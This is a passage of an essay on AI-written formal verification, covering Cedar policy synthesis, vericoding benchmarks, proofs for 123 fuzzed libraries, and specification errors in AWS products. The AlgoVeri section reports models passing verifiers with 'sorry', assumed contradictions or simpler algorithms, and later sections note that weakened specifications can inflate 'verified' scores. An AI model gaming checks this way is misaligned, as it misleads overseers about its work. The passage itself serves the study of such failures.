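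| Requests on the list | Fully repaired without the report | Fully repaired with the report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

The solver's report helped a lot on short lists and hardly at all on the longest. These results come from CodeLlama-7B, the best of four small open models in the study, so a current model would probably manage longer lists. Checking took very little of the repair time. With ten requests and the solver's report, a repair took 136.5 seconds on average, of which the solver used 0.27 seconds.

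For a full repair in this experiment, the solver confirmed only the decisions on the list, so the policy could still allow an unwanted request that nobody had listed. A bound written as a policy avoids this problem because it covers every request.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses such bounds for Cedar policies. The system first turns written requirements into "floors", which are requests the policy must allow, and "ceilings", which limit what it may allow. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album with her band and producer, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The floor for band members covers downloads of tracks that are not under embargo. The ceiling rules out everyone except the band and the producer, and any download of an embargoed track.

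The model breaks the requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves them one by one. The system computes the floors and ceilings and locks them before the model writes the policy. If a draft omits the embargo rule, the solver returns a counterexample in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. The model receives this counterexample with an instruction to tighten the policy.

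An experiment on 100 tasks with ready-made targets separates the effects of the different kinds of help. All runs used GPT-5.5:

- With only the requirements and the vocabulary for the policy, the model met the target on 85 tasks in one attempt.
- When it also saw the target, it met it on 84, but its failures were much smaller. The average number of violations fell from 15.58 to 0.27.
- With the solver's raw output and repeated attempts, it succeeded on 94.
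- With feedback that also indicated whether to tighten or loosen the policy, it succeeded on all 100.

It is easier for a policy to meet a target than to do what the organization wanted. To test whether policies did what was wanted, the researchers built 200 cases with a known correct policy, which they withheld from the model. GPT-6-Luna matched the correct policy in 66.0% of cases when it wrote the policy directly, and in 89.0% with the full AutoCedar system. The gap was much larger on requirements for a medical records system. The directly written policy correctly decided 51 of the 189 requests its vocabulary could express, while AutoCedar's policy correctly decided 179 of the 181 that its own vocabulary could express.

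Solver feedback on the finished policy probably explains little of this improvement. Vatsa and colleagues note that joining the floors already produces a policy that passes every target their system computes. The improvement must therefore come mostly from splitting the requirements into small pieces and having each one checked and approved. The solver also helps at that stage by rejecting conditions that contradict each other.

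### Where the bound comes from

AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 cases, and all 197 policies passed every check against their targets. Nineteen were still wrong because their targets were wrong. Seventeen of these, about one in twelve of the verified policies, allowed requests that the correct policy denies. This rate could be higher in practice because the test requirements were more explicit than real documents usually are. Human review might lower it, but the study did not test how many errors reviewers would catch.

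The album example shows how such an error can arise. If the system records "band member" as a job title, a member of any band can download the tracks, but if it records who belongs to each band, only members of the musician's own band can download them. The solver accepts a policy built on either reading, so a reviewer has to notice the difference before the target is fixed.

Using the old policy as the bound avoids writing a new bound, but it assumes that the old policy was right. If P already gave a former contractor access, a rewrite that kept this access would pass the check for new access. When the organization wants to grant new access, the check fails, so someone has to approve the exception. *Stratified abstraction of access control policies*, which presents the analysis behind Access Analyzer's findings, says that the problem of deciding whether a policy is correct "has bedeviled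 formal methods" since their invention.

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers raise an objection, the "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox", that they consider fundamental to having AI write policies. They argue that if an administrator can supply a complete and unambiguous specification, ordinary software can turn it into a policy and no AI is needed. If the specification is ambiguous, they argue, there is nothing to verify the AI's policy against.

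A bound can be useful even when it is partial, though the argument is persuasive for a complete specification, and AutoCedar's floors are a good example. Stedi's rule that employees never see customer data leaves most of a policy open. An AI model can write the rest while a solver verifies that the policy obeys that rule for every request. The organization then has a guarantee against the harm it fears most, but it still has to test or review whether the policy works as intended.

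Even a correct counterexample needs someone to interpret it. In the worked example, the solver may find that Q allows reads from vpc-c while P does not. If vpc-c belongs to a supplier, the AI has made a dangerous mistake. If the company opened vpc-c last week for its own analysts, P is out of date and the company wants the new access. The formulas and the solver's answer are the same in both cases.

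## Proof-checked code written by AI

A solver can usually compare two access policies without help because policies have no loops. Programs have loops and change memory as they run, so a verifier often needs loop invariants and other hints. AI models now write these hints along with the code, and a solver or proof checker accepts or rejects the result.

### A function and its contract

A verified program consists of a specification, an implementation and a proof that every run of the implementation meets the specification. In Dafny, the language AWS used for its first model of Cedar, programmers write all three together. This Dafny function looks for the largest number in a list:

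```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length && forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list is not empty. The `ensures` line is the postcondition that no number in the list is larger than the result *m*. Together they form the function's contract.

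The programmer only has to supply the `invariant` line of the proof here. The invariant is that after the loop has processed the first *i* numbers, *m* is at least as large as each of them. Dafny's SMT solver confirms that this is true when the loop starts and stays true on every pass. When the loop ends, *i* equals the length of the list, so the invariant implies the postcondition. Harder programs need more hints. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) also lists assertions, which are intermediate facts for the solver, and `decreases` clauses, which show that the loop ends by giving a quantity that shrinks on each pass.

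An AI model writes such a program by trial and error. Its first draft of the invariant might have `k <= i` instead of `k < i`. Since *i* is 1 when the loop starts, this invariant requires *m* to be at least as large as `a[1]`, which the program has not read yet. The verifier reports that it cannot prove the invariant at the start of the loop. The model reads the error, changes `<=` to `<` and resubmits the program, and the verifier accepts it.

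In this example the code was right from the beginning and only the proof was wrong. A solver can also fail on a correct proof. Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes solvers that run for hours on some problems with no sign of whether they will finish. Langley says experienced users therefore develop "a sixth sense" for which problems a solver can handle.

The contract above would also accept a function that returned the largest number plus one, because no number in the list is larger than that. To rule this out, the programmer would add a second `ensures` line requiring *m* to be in the list, and the loop would need another invariant.

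### How models score

In vericoding, a model is given a specification and writes both the code and a proof that the code meets it. The vericoding benchmark of 2025 collected more than 12,000 tasks in Dafny, Lean and Verus, the tool Amazon uses to prove Rust code correct. Models solved over 80% of the Dafny tasks and over 40% of the Verus tasks. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the many easy tasks inflated these scores. The tasks also differed between languages, so success might mean proving a program fully correct in one language but proving only that it stays within the bounds of an array in another.

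The AlgoVeri paper tested models on its own benchmark, for which experts wrote contracts for 77 textbook algorithms and data structures, such as red-black trees and network flow. Each contract has the same meaning in all three languages. A model received the contract and a description of the algorithm, then had up to 15 rounds (eight for GPT-5.3 Codex) to repair its work using the verifier's error messages. A language model then reviewed the accepted programs and rejected any that cheated or used a different algorithm from the one requested.

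The first figure in each cell is the share of the 77 tasks on which the verifier accepted the program. The second is the share that also passed the review.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten attempts | 44.2% / 28.6% | 13.0% / 10.4% | 26.0% / 14.3% |

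Error messages helped the stronger model, Gemini-3 Flash, nearly triple its success rate in Dafny between its first draft and its last repair. The open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving early and gained more from starting again than from further repairs. Dafny's solver handles routine steps, so the models mainly had to work out the logic. In Verus they often wrote code that the tool could not parse, and in Lean they had to find each proof step and sometimes cited lemmas that do not exist.

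The review rejected half of the Lean programs by GPT-5.3 Codex that had passed the verifier. Zhao and colleagues found two kinds of failure across the benchmark. Some programs used a command such as Lean's `sorry`, which leaves a step unproved, or assumed a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Engineers can block such commands automatically. Other programs used a simpler method than the one requested, for example by leaving out the shortcut that makes a data structure fast. Their proofs were valid because the contract did not cover speed.

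Improving how a system repairs failed proofs can raise its scores without changing the model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a system that splits a Lean proof into smaller goals, attempts each one and uses the verifier's diagnostics to revise failed attempts. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks, the same model succeeded on 46.2% with ordinary repair and 69.2% with the full system. On Verina, another Lean benchmark, the system solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Tan also tried tasks from a Rust cryptography library used in the messaging app Signal, but the early results were weak.

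Passing tests is much easier for models than proving correctness. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* compares the two on 20 Verina tasks, using Claude and OpenAI models up to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The success rate for proofs was 75 to 95 percentage points below the rate for tests. The models had to prove facts about a reference program rather than their own code, so the gap doesn't measure how many bugs their code contained.

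AI companies have since released stronger models, so none of these scores is a ceiling. They are more useful for comparing languages and methods.

Benchmarks of this kind need many specifications, which take experts a long time to write. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) introduces an open-source tool that turns a project's existing tests into verification tasks. These tasks catch buggy solutions that the tests alone miss.

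### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest demonstration so far also started from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for faults in open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes arbitrary data to part of a library, such as an image decoder. Even years of fuzzing can miss an input that crashes the library.

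Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Frontier Red Team and the company Theorem used Claude to turn fuzz tests into proofs. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on any of the more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> possible inputs under 64 MB.

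Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Smith (2026) gives their total length in his headline, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, which works out to an average of about 750,000 lines per entry point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that Claude produced a billion lines for the project, but the guarantee does not depend on the length.

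Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs for those programs cover only the patched versions, so they do not protect anyone still running the old ones. Claude failed to prove some of the other targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for the unproved targets, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited outsiders to check the work. The 239 entry points include only successes, so they do not show how often Claude would succeed on a library chosen at random.

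The theorems also describe a simpler computer than most people use. They assume a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, a formal model of Linux, and single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to a different C library, glibc, when the program starts.

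The proofs are still good evidence for those users, because a mistake in a library's source code will often cause the same fault on every processor. But the guarantee does not cover them, because a different compiler can introduce errors and some libraries contain separate hand-written code for each type of processor.

Leip's team at the security company Zellic, working with V12, is trying to close this gap. They began in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had proved a security property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc. The harder platform adds a lot of work even for simple operations. Comparing two pieces of text takes 14 RISC-V instructions with four branches in the C library in Anthropic's setup, but 316 instructions with 45 jumps in the version glibc selected for Zellic's processor.

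Zellic's theorem assumes that the program runs on one specific processor and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem still holds if the program crashes while glibc is starting up, before the main code begins. The result is a proof of concept for x86 and covers far less software than the RISC-V work.

### Finding bugs with Project C2

AWS has also combined AI models with automated reasoning to find bugs. In *Project C2*, a post written with his AWS colleague Soonho Kong, Brooker (2026) reports that the method found over 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects. AWS sent fixes to the maintainers. It also uses the method on Aurora, DynamoDB and its disk service EBS, and has begun to offer it to selected customers.

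Many of the bugs depend on timing. In a race condition, a system fails only when two of its parts act in an unlucky order, as in the DynamoDB outage of October 2025. The number of possible orders grows very quickly. Brooker says that a single round of Paxos, a protocol that lets several machines agree on a value, can happen in more than 90,000 orders among three machines, even without counting lost messages. In AWS's experience, even the best AI models cannot work through so many cases unaided, but mathematical tools can.

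The bugs cluster in code that handles errors and failures. That code runs rarely, so ordinary tests seldom exercise it, yet it has to work when something else breaks.

Finding bugs gives weaker assurance than a proof because one faulty run can reveal a bug, but ruling out bugs requires an argument about every run. The 800 bugs average about 36 per project. Fixing them improves the software, but the count sets no upper limit on how many are left. If C2 found nothing in a project, the code might be correct, or it might contain kinds of bugs that C2 does not detect.

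Engineers can estimate how many bugs remain by comparing two independent searches. Suppose each search finds 40 bugs, and 20 of these are found by both. Each search found half of the other's bugs, which suggests that it found about half of all the bugs, for a total of about 80. The two searches found 60 different bugs between them, so about 20 remain. This calculation assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. The bugs that both searches miss are probably harder to find than average, so the number remaining is likely to be higher.

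A proof does give an upper limit of zero, but only for the property it states and under its assumptions. The proofs for the 123 libraries treat each program as a single thread, so they do not cover races between threads, which are among the bugs C2 is used to find. A company that uses a library with a valid proof could therefore still have good reason to run C2 on its own multithreaded code.

Trying to prove software correct is also an effective way to find bugs. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes verification work on the Monad blockchain that exposed bugs Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. The head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize one of the company's software kits in Lean and sometimes TLA+. This led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

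In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that those bugs were real but argue that such an exercise does not show that the code is correct, because the AI also wrote the formal model and specification that the proofs are about.

### What is left of the cost objection

The old objection to proofs was that they took too much work for most software. Langley cites a retrospective on seL4, the verified operating system core that protected DARPA's helicopter. The seL4 engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. CompCert, the verified C compiler, has eight lines of proof for each line of code, according to the Dafny post.

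AI has sharply reduced the labor of verifying code in several recent projects. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain contracts. A borrow checker stops programs from using references to data in unsafe ways. With Claude's help, Sergey finished the 39,000 lines in 27 working days, instead of an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and filled in routine cases. New proof strategies still needed human insight, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

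The saving depends on an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. Even so, the results for 123 libraries in a few weeks are hard to explain unless proofs now take much less effort, since 180 million lines would be far beyond any human team.

The length of a proof now matters less, because nobody has to read it. Langley points out that once engineers have stated the right theorem, only the existence of its proof matters, except that they have to repair proofs when the code changes and a complicated proof can make the checker run out of memory. He thinks AI may handle most repairs, but engineers would still have to keep proofs small enough to check.

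Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects cheaper proofs to change which software is worth verifying. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would then prefer the proven code to handwritten code. This makes sense for code with a good contract, but without one, reviewers would still have to work out what the program was supposed to do.

Some work remains, but much of it is done only once. Leip observes that the checker and the formal model of a processor can be reused for many programs, and that the statements about each program are much shorter than their proofs.

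The objection that proofs take too much work is therefore much weaker for single-threaded code with a simple property to prove. It remains stronger for systems like ShardStore, whose engineers decided in 2021 that full verification was impractical. One reason was the work of writing proofs, which AI has reduced. But ShardStore also runs many operations at once and has to survive crashes partway through them, which is harder to verify than anything the 123-library proofs covered.

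### Narrow properties and full behavior

The theorems for the 123 libraries are narrow. A decompression program that always returned the wrong file would satisfy its theorem as long as it exited normally. Ruling out memory errors is still valuable, because attackers often use them to take control of a program. The narrow theorems also made it possible to cover so many libraries, because "exits normally" means the same thing for an image decoder and a database, so nobody had to define correct output separately for each one.

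A program's full behavior is easy to specify when an existing program defines it. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Aristotle, an AI agent from the company Harmonic, fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original. AWS had done much the same with its authorization engine.

Translation offers the same advantage. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a system that automatically generated the correctness specifications for 1,276 translations, so nobody had to define "correct" for each one. Theorem estimates that the verification alone would have taken people two and a half years of labor.

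The strongest evidence that AI can prove more than the absence of crashes comes from Google DeepMind. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the Signal protocol in the compiled code of its standard library. These properties include two that a crash-free program could easily lack: forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that conversations can become secure again after a theft.

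The AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about Signal's unmodified code. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and Lean's kernel accepted a proof only if it matched the approved specifications. To accept the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which is about 1/250 the length of the proof but more than 15 times the length of the original Lean model of Cedar.

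Other large efforts prove facts about a copy of the code. Python has no complete formal definition, and in practice its standard interpreter, CPython, defines the language. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work.

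By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed this review, about 16% of CPython. The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. As with Cedar, testing is the only check that the program people run behaves like the proven Lean version.

Even a proof about the program itself doesn't cover the software it runs on. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) recounts a test in which Claude helped run a Lean-verified program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the application code, but it did find two bugs outside the proofs, including one in the Lean runtime, the support code that Lean programs need to run. This is a good result for the proofs, but it also shows why it matters which parts of a product they cover. Keles similarly complains that people mean very different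 things when they call a system "formally verified".

New software often has no older version to match and no simple property that captures what its users need. Models can also draft specifications. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) judged 98.8% of the specifications Claude wrote for a benchmark of basic programming problems to be arguably valid. A hospital's scheduling system is much harder to specify, because its staff may disagree about which patient should go first.

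## Who writes the specification, and how it can be wrong

At AWS, the people who wrote or reviewed a specification usually knew the component well. Tim Rath designed DynamoDB's replication mechanism before he wrote its formal model, so he knew which failures it had to survive, including any that no document mentioned. An AI model that drafts a specification from a few sentences of English has only those sentences and its general knowledge. The person who wrote the sentences often cannot read the specification, because it is in formal logic. If the same model also writes the program, it may misread the request in the same way both times. The program would then match the specification and the proof would be valid, even though both the program and the specification are wrong.

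### The sorted list

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns a sorted list, and a model turns the request into one postcondition about the output list *out*:

*out*[*i*] ≤ *out*[*j*] for all positions *i* < *j*.

This is a correct definition of "in order". But a verifier would accept a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two entries that could be in the wrong order.

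The specification needs a second clause that relates the output to the input, and some obvious candidates are too weak. The table shows which outputs several versions allow when the input is 3, 1, 3.

| What the specification requires | A wrong output it accepts |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | The empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It is in order and contains the same values as the input | 1, 3 |
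| It is in order and contains each value as often as the input does | None |

The last version also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. In Dafny this takes one more line, `ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)`, where a multiset records how often each value occurs. The specification is now complete for whole numbers, since each input has exactly one acceptable output. It would be incomplete for employee records sorted by salary, because the request doesn't specify whether the highest salary comes first or how to order people with equal pay.

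A specification can also be too strict. If the model had written < instead of ≤ in the postcondition, no program could meet the specification for the input 3, 1, 3, and the failed proof would alert someone to the mistake. A precondition that is too strict produces no such warning. If the precondition required the input to have no repeated values, the proof would succeed but guarantee nothing about 3, 1, 3. The most worrying errors are therefore postconditions that are too loose and preconditions that are too strict, because a verifier accepts the program in both cases.

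### How often models get specifications wrong

Programming contests offer a good way to measure these errors. On the contest site Codeforces, competitors try to break each other's solutions with difficult inputs called hacks. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used hacks and the site's official tests to grade specifications that models wrote for 581 contest problems. For each problem, the model received a description in English and wrote a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, the Rust verifier. It had 75 minutes and $2.50 of computation, and could run Verus on three sample cases.

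Specifications cannot normally run like programs, so the researchers extended Verus to turn them into Rust functions that accept or reject a given case. The average problem had 234 test cases. These included valid inputs and correct outputs, which the specification should accept, and invalid inputs and wrong outputs, which it should reject. A specification passed only if it handled every case correctly.

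| Model | Accepts every case it should | Also rejects every case it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6, the best open model | 29.1% | 25.5% |

The gap between the columns is the share of specifications that accept all the right cases but also some wrong ones. For GPT-5.3 Codex, it was almost one in five. One faulty specification accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor when the problem asked for pairs without one. Many of the open models' failures were specifications that did not compile.

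Writing a correct specification seems to be a separate skill from writing correct code. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had only one right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. The model solved 153 of them in Python. It was also unreliable at checking its own specifications, approving 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed the tests.

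These scores are much lower than the one Sosso and colleagues reported for Claude, but that study used more basic problems and no hacks. AI companies have since released stronger models, but contest problems state their input limits and expected output explicitly, which ordinary requests rarely do. A specification that passes 234 tests may still be wrong on another case.

A failed proof also does not show whether the code or the specification is at fault. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang and Sun, 2026) presents VeriGen-C, an October 2026 system that writes a C program and its specification together. In one example, the program must find the first place where a number occurs in an array. The verifier ran out of time on a version that stepped through the array with a pointer. A version that kept the current position and the result in named variables passed, because the specification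 could refer to those variables.

When a proof fails, VeriGen-C repairs either the specification alone or both parts. This could lead it to weaken the specification until the proof succeeds, so it then compares each verified specification with the original request. It rejects those that are empty shells, inconsistent or unclear. Wang and Sun counted only programs that passed both the verifier and this comparison, and compared VeriGen-C with a baseline that had a single attempt:

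| Set of tasks | Baseline | VeriGen-C |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 5.5% | 44.5% |
| FM-Bench | 44.3% | 80.0% |
| LiveCodeBench Lite | 6.5% | 58.7% |

Part of the improvement may come from having more attempts. The comparison with the request also requires only that the specification keep some substantial content. A sorting specification that required the output to be in order, but not to be a rearrangement of the input, might qualify, so some of the specifications counted as successes could be incomplete.

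*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Its benchmark has 400 problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. A model receives only the request and the function's signature, and must write its own specification and then code that meets it. For each problem, the researchers listed in advance the obligations that a good specification must include. A solver checks whether the model's postconditions imply these obligations. For preconditions, the expected condition must imply the model's version, so a model gets no credit for limiting its function to easy inputs.

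Under this system, the specification that required only order would cover one of the two obligations for sorting, or 50%. The program that returns an empty list would pass the verifier, but the problem would count as a failure because success requires both full coverage and a proof. Qian and colleagues tested four models and found that the models' own specifications were a major bottleneck. More sophisticated specifications did not necessarily raise the share of programs that passed the verifier, since a fuller specification leaves more to prove. A company that reports only how much of its AI-written code is "verified" can therefore raise that figure by using weaker specifications.

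### Automated Reasoning checks in Bedrock

AWS sells a product that formalizes ordinary language for customers who know no logic. Amazon Bedrock is its service for running AI models, and Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) explains how a customer sets them up, using a mortgage lender as its example. The checks work in three steps:

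1. The customer uploads a document of up to about 100 pages, and a language model translates it into formal rules.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into logic.
3. A solver compares the translated answer with the rules.

Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 1*, imagine a chatbot that tells a customer he can get a conventional mortgage with 8% down when the lender requires 20%. In simplified form, the rule and the answer are:

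Rule: conventional ∧ approved → down payment ≥ 20%

Answer: conventional ∧ approved ∧ down payment = 8%

No values make both the rules and the answer true, so the solver reports "invalid". It reports "valid" if the answer follows from the rules, and "satisfiable" if the answer could be true or false depending on other facts.

The solver's step is sound if the solver has no bugs, but the translations can be wrong. Suppose page 60 of the lender's document lets veterans put down 5%, and the translation omits this exception. The solver would then reject a correct answer to a veteran. Or suppose the translation of the chatbot's answer drops the word "conventional". The lender may also offer insured mortgages with smaller down payments, so the solver would return "satisfiable" for a wrong answer.

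Buliani and colleagues write that a verdict of "valid" rests on a mathematical proof and that "there is no confidence interval." This is true of the solver's step but not of the whole product, since AWS lets customers set a confidence threshold for the translation from ordinary language into logic.

The launch post does not define the "up to 99% verification accuracy" in its title. AWS News' *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes it as accuracy in detecting correct responses, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still advertises "up to 99% accuracy". The closest published measurement is in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues from the team that built the product. It reports more than 99% "soundness", meaning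 that the checks very rarely approve a statement that does not follow from the rules.

This differs from the usual meaning of accuracy, the share of all answers that a check judges correctly. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and a check approves 300 of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones. The check withholds approval from 99% of the wrong answers, and 99.7% of the answers it approves are correct. But it also fails to approve 600 correct answers, so it judges only 39.9% of all answers correctly. A customer therefore also needs to know how many correct answers a check fails to approve.

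The 99% figure also measures only how well the product checks statements against a set of formal rules. It does not measure how often the product turns a company's document into the right rules. If a lender's formal rules omit the exception for veterans, the product could have a perfect soundness score against those rules and the lender could still turn veterans away.

A valid answer can mislead the customer even when the translation is correct. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that people routinely infer more from a statement than it logically implies. For example, "You need at least 20% down" may follow from the lender's rules, but a customer with 20% down and a poor credit score may wrongly conclude that she qualifies. They suggest asking language models to look for such misleading conclusions,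 because the models tend to draw the same inferences as people.

### Kiro's requirements analysis

Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, formalizes requirements before it writes any code. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains that a language model first rewrites vague requirements as testable rules of the form "when this happens, the system shall do that". A model then translates the rules into logic, and a solver looks for contradictions and gaps. The post gives five rules for an online shop:

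- R1: When a customer submits an order and the item is in stock, fulfill the order.
- R2: When a customer submits an order and the item is not in stock, place it on backorder.
- R3: Never place an order on backorder.
- R4: When a customer cancels an order, refund all payments for it.
- R5: Do not fulfill an order that is canceled and refunded.

R2 and R3 clearly conflict, but a solver asked only whether all five rules can be true together would find no problem. They are all true as long as nobody orders an item that is out of stock. Kiro therefore asks whether the rules can all be true when R2's condition applies:

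submitted ∧ ¬in stock

R2 then requires a backorder and R3 forbids it, so no solution exists. The solver reports R2 and R3 as the smallest set of rules responsible.

Another conflict is harder to notice. If a customer resubmits an order that the shop has canceled and refunded, and the item is in stock, R1 requires the shop to fulfill the order and R5 forbids it. To find gaps, Kiro searches for a situation in which none of R1, R2, R4 and R5 applies. One such gap is an order already in the system that the customer is neither submitting nor canceling.

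The solver can also find problems that would never occur in practice. For example, the shop's website might not let customers resubmit canceled orders, but nobody wrote this down because every employee knows it. Kiro's developers call such unstated knowledge the "dark matter" of requirements. Kiro prompts a model several times for the missing facts and keeps those that come up often enough. In Kiro's own evaluation, models were good at formalizing explicitly stated rules, but extracting this background knowledge still needed work.

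The post's figure of 60% comes from a 2025 experiment in which Larbi and colleagues made clear prompts ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Of the syntactically valid code that models then wrote, 60% to 90% did the wrong thing. The experiment is a good reason to clarify requirements, but it did not measure how many faults Kiro finds or misses.

### Platzer's objection

André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, objects that nobody can ever know whether a translation from English into logic is right. A proof connects formal statements, and an English sentence is not a formal statement. To prove that a formula means the same as the sentence, someone would first have to express the sentence's meaning in logic, which would be another translation. Kiro's post largely concedes the point by saying that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct.

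Platzer is right that certainty is impossible, and this is a strong objection to advertising such products as mathematical proof that a chatbot's answers are true. But the same uncertainty applies to specifications that people write. Rath could not prove that his model captured everything customers expect of a database, but his work was still valuable because it found a serious bug. Developers who use AI to write specifications can also find many translation errors, though they can never rule out all of them.

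### Partial remedies

One remedy is to show users examples instead of formulas. Users can see that a sorting function should not turn 3, 1, 2 into an empty list, even if they cannot read the postcondition that allows it. Kiro presents behaviors that the rules allow or forbid and asks whether the user intended them. Bedrock generates scenarios from its formal rules, and the customer marks each one as possible or impossible.

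Examples reveal errors only in the cases that users see. If the lender's formal rules have no variable for military service, no scenario generated from those rules will mention a veteran. A test based on the original document might, and Bedrock can now generate such tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). But the model that writes them could overlook page 60 as well. The results from Verus-SpecGym suggest that users should also see plenty of cases the specification ought to reject. Correct cases alone would have made GPT-5.3 Codex look much better than it was. Kiro usually has too many scenarios to show, so a language model picks out the surprising ones and may miss one that matters.

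Developers can also compare several translations of the same sentence. Kiro has a model translate each requirement repeatedly, and a solver groups the translations that are logically equivalent. It then measures the disagreement as semantic entropy. In the usual formula, where *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of translations in group *k*, this is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*k*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub>.

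If all ten translations agree, *H* is 0, and Kiro accepts the shared meaning. If all ten differ, *H* is about 3.3, and Kiro discards them because the requirement needs rewording. Kiro might translate the requirement "remove the record" as permanent deletion six times and as only hiding the record from users four times, which gives an *H* of about 0.97. At intermediate values like this, Kiro asks the user which meaning they intended. Bedrock also translates each answer several times and checks whether the results are equivalent.

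Comparing translations exposes ambiguous wording and random slips, but not mistakes that all the translations share. If a model made random errors in 10% of its translations, three independent translations would all be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if the model consistently misread one request in ten because of its wording, all three translations would be wrong for 10% of requests. If ten translations of "return a sorted list" all omit the requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input, *H* is 0 and the wrong translation looks like a confident one. Using different models should help, though models trained on similar text may share some misreadings.

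Consistency checks catch another group of errors. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's written instructions into Cedar policies. Ordinary software checks the draft policies for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A language model handles the harder question of whether the policies mean the same as the instructions. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) makes a similar distinction when scoring translations of logic puzzles, separately counting those that fail to run and those that run but give the wrong answer.

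A specification can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. The first sorting specification, for example, covers every input and has no contradictions, since many programs satisfy it. Greenlight, a new AWS service, uses a language model to draft rules for agents. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the industry analyst Frank Dickson says of the service that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right.

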